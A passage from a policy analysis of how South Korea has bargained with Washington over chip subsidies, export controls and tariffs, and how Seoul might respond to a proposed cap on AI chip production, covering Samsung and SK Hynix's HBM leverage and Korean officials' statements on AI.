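| Subsidy limits, 2023 | The 5% limit | A 10% limit | Left to the companies |
| Micron, 2023 | Perhaps some restraint | Unclear | Avoided |
| Chipmaking tools, 2024 | A review | A multinational approach | Avoided |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | A signature | Unclear | Yes |

The evidence is strongest that Seoul bargains over terms. It did so over the subsidy limits and the 2025 tariffs, and it also won waivers for the plants in China after the 2022 export controls. It sometimes bargains in public, as it did in its comments on the subsidy rule. From 2022 to 2024 Seoul mostly complied late or in part, but it completed the THAAD deployment at considerable cost. That decision concerned defence against North Korea, and Seoul would be unlikely to accept comparable losses for a cap unless it came to see advanced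 AI as a comparable threat.

Seoul's habit of avoiding public commitments may be weakening, though the San Francisco Declaration is a single case with few known obligations and isn't much evidence. The president's party seems to matter less than one might expect. Seoul hesitated over Chip 4 under Yoon, a conservative who wanted closer ties with Washington, and joined the declaration under Lee, who was rebuilding ties with Beijing.

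These cases are also a biased sample. They are known because journalists noticed a conflict. If Seoul quietly agreed to an American request, or quietly talked Washington out of one, the press probably wouldn't have reported it. Seoul may therefore have cooperated readily, and refused successfully, more often than the public record shows.

### Why a limit on Korean production could go differently

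Apart from THAAD, American requests concerned which customers Korean companies could serve, how they ran their plants in China, or which group Seoul would join. The main danger for Korea was that Beijing would retaliate. Under an output cap, the main harm could be certain and immediate, because Samsung and SK Hynix would have to leave capacity in Korea idle or use it for something else. Seoul's years of experience in calming Beijing would not help it avoid that harm.

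Korea also has a stronger bargaining position than it did in 2023, when memory was plentiful and HBM was a small business. Buyers now can't get enough memory, and AI companies can't build their chips without Korean HBM. Seoul could ask for much more than the 10% it requested then, and would find it easier to refuse, even though the two companies' share of DRAM has, if anything, fallen. AMRO put that share at roughly three-quarters of supply, while TrendForce put it at about two-thirds of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

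Seoul's response to the American complaint of November 2026 about excess capacity is the closest recent test of its attitude to limits on domestic production. The industry ministry rejected the finding, arguing that market demand and the companies' own investment decisions drive Korean production, and said it was not considering major changes to industrial policy, according to *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026). Days later President Lee defended state support for the planned chip complex in the southwest, for which Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won, according to *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (Yi, 2026).

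Seoul kept bargaining while it argued. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said that keeping the 15% tariff would be "more than a good result". On 1 December officials and companies met to prepare written comments due on 5 January and hearings that begin on 25 January, The Korea Herald reports. 안 (2026) points out in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* that the proposed tariff doesn't cover chips, because Washington handles them under a different law. If Seoul refuses to change its plans and the rate rises to 25%, exporters of other goods would pay the higher tariff because Seoul defended its chip plants. That makes its resistance stronger evidence of its commitment to the plants, although it may still give ground. A professor of chip engineering told The Korea Times that Washington really wants more plants in the United States.

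South Korea sometimes organises production cuts at home. In August 2025 ten petrochemical companies agreed, under government pressure, to close up to a quarter of their capacity for making basic chemicals from naphtha. They were losing money because China had built so many plants. The precedent suggests that Seoul does not object in principle to limiting output, and that it can get rival companies to share the cuts. It also suggests that cuts are easier to secure when an industry is in trouble, and in late 2026 Korean memory makers are doing better than ever.

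### Korean statements on limiting AI chips

No Korean minister, political party or chipmaker appears to have said publicly whether the world should limit its output of AI chips. Officials' statements about AI suggest they want more of these chips. In July 2026 Korean companies agreed partnerships worth $950 billion with global technology firms, and President Lee presented the country as a test bed and production platform for AI, according to *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026).

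Ha Jung-woo, the vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, argued in August that Korea must keep building its own AI. He said Washington could cut off access to the best foreign models at any time, as it had shown in June by imposing an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). A cap negotiated by Washington and Beijing could easily deepen that fear, because Korea would have fewer chips for building its own models. A guaranteed share of the chips still made, or guaranteed access to foreign models, might ease that fear better than money would.

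Nobody in Seoul has taken a position on a cap, so no minister would have to back down to support one. But Samsung and SK Hynix now regularly take part in the government's talks on chip controls, so they would probably be among the first it consulted.
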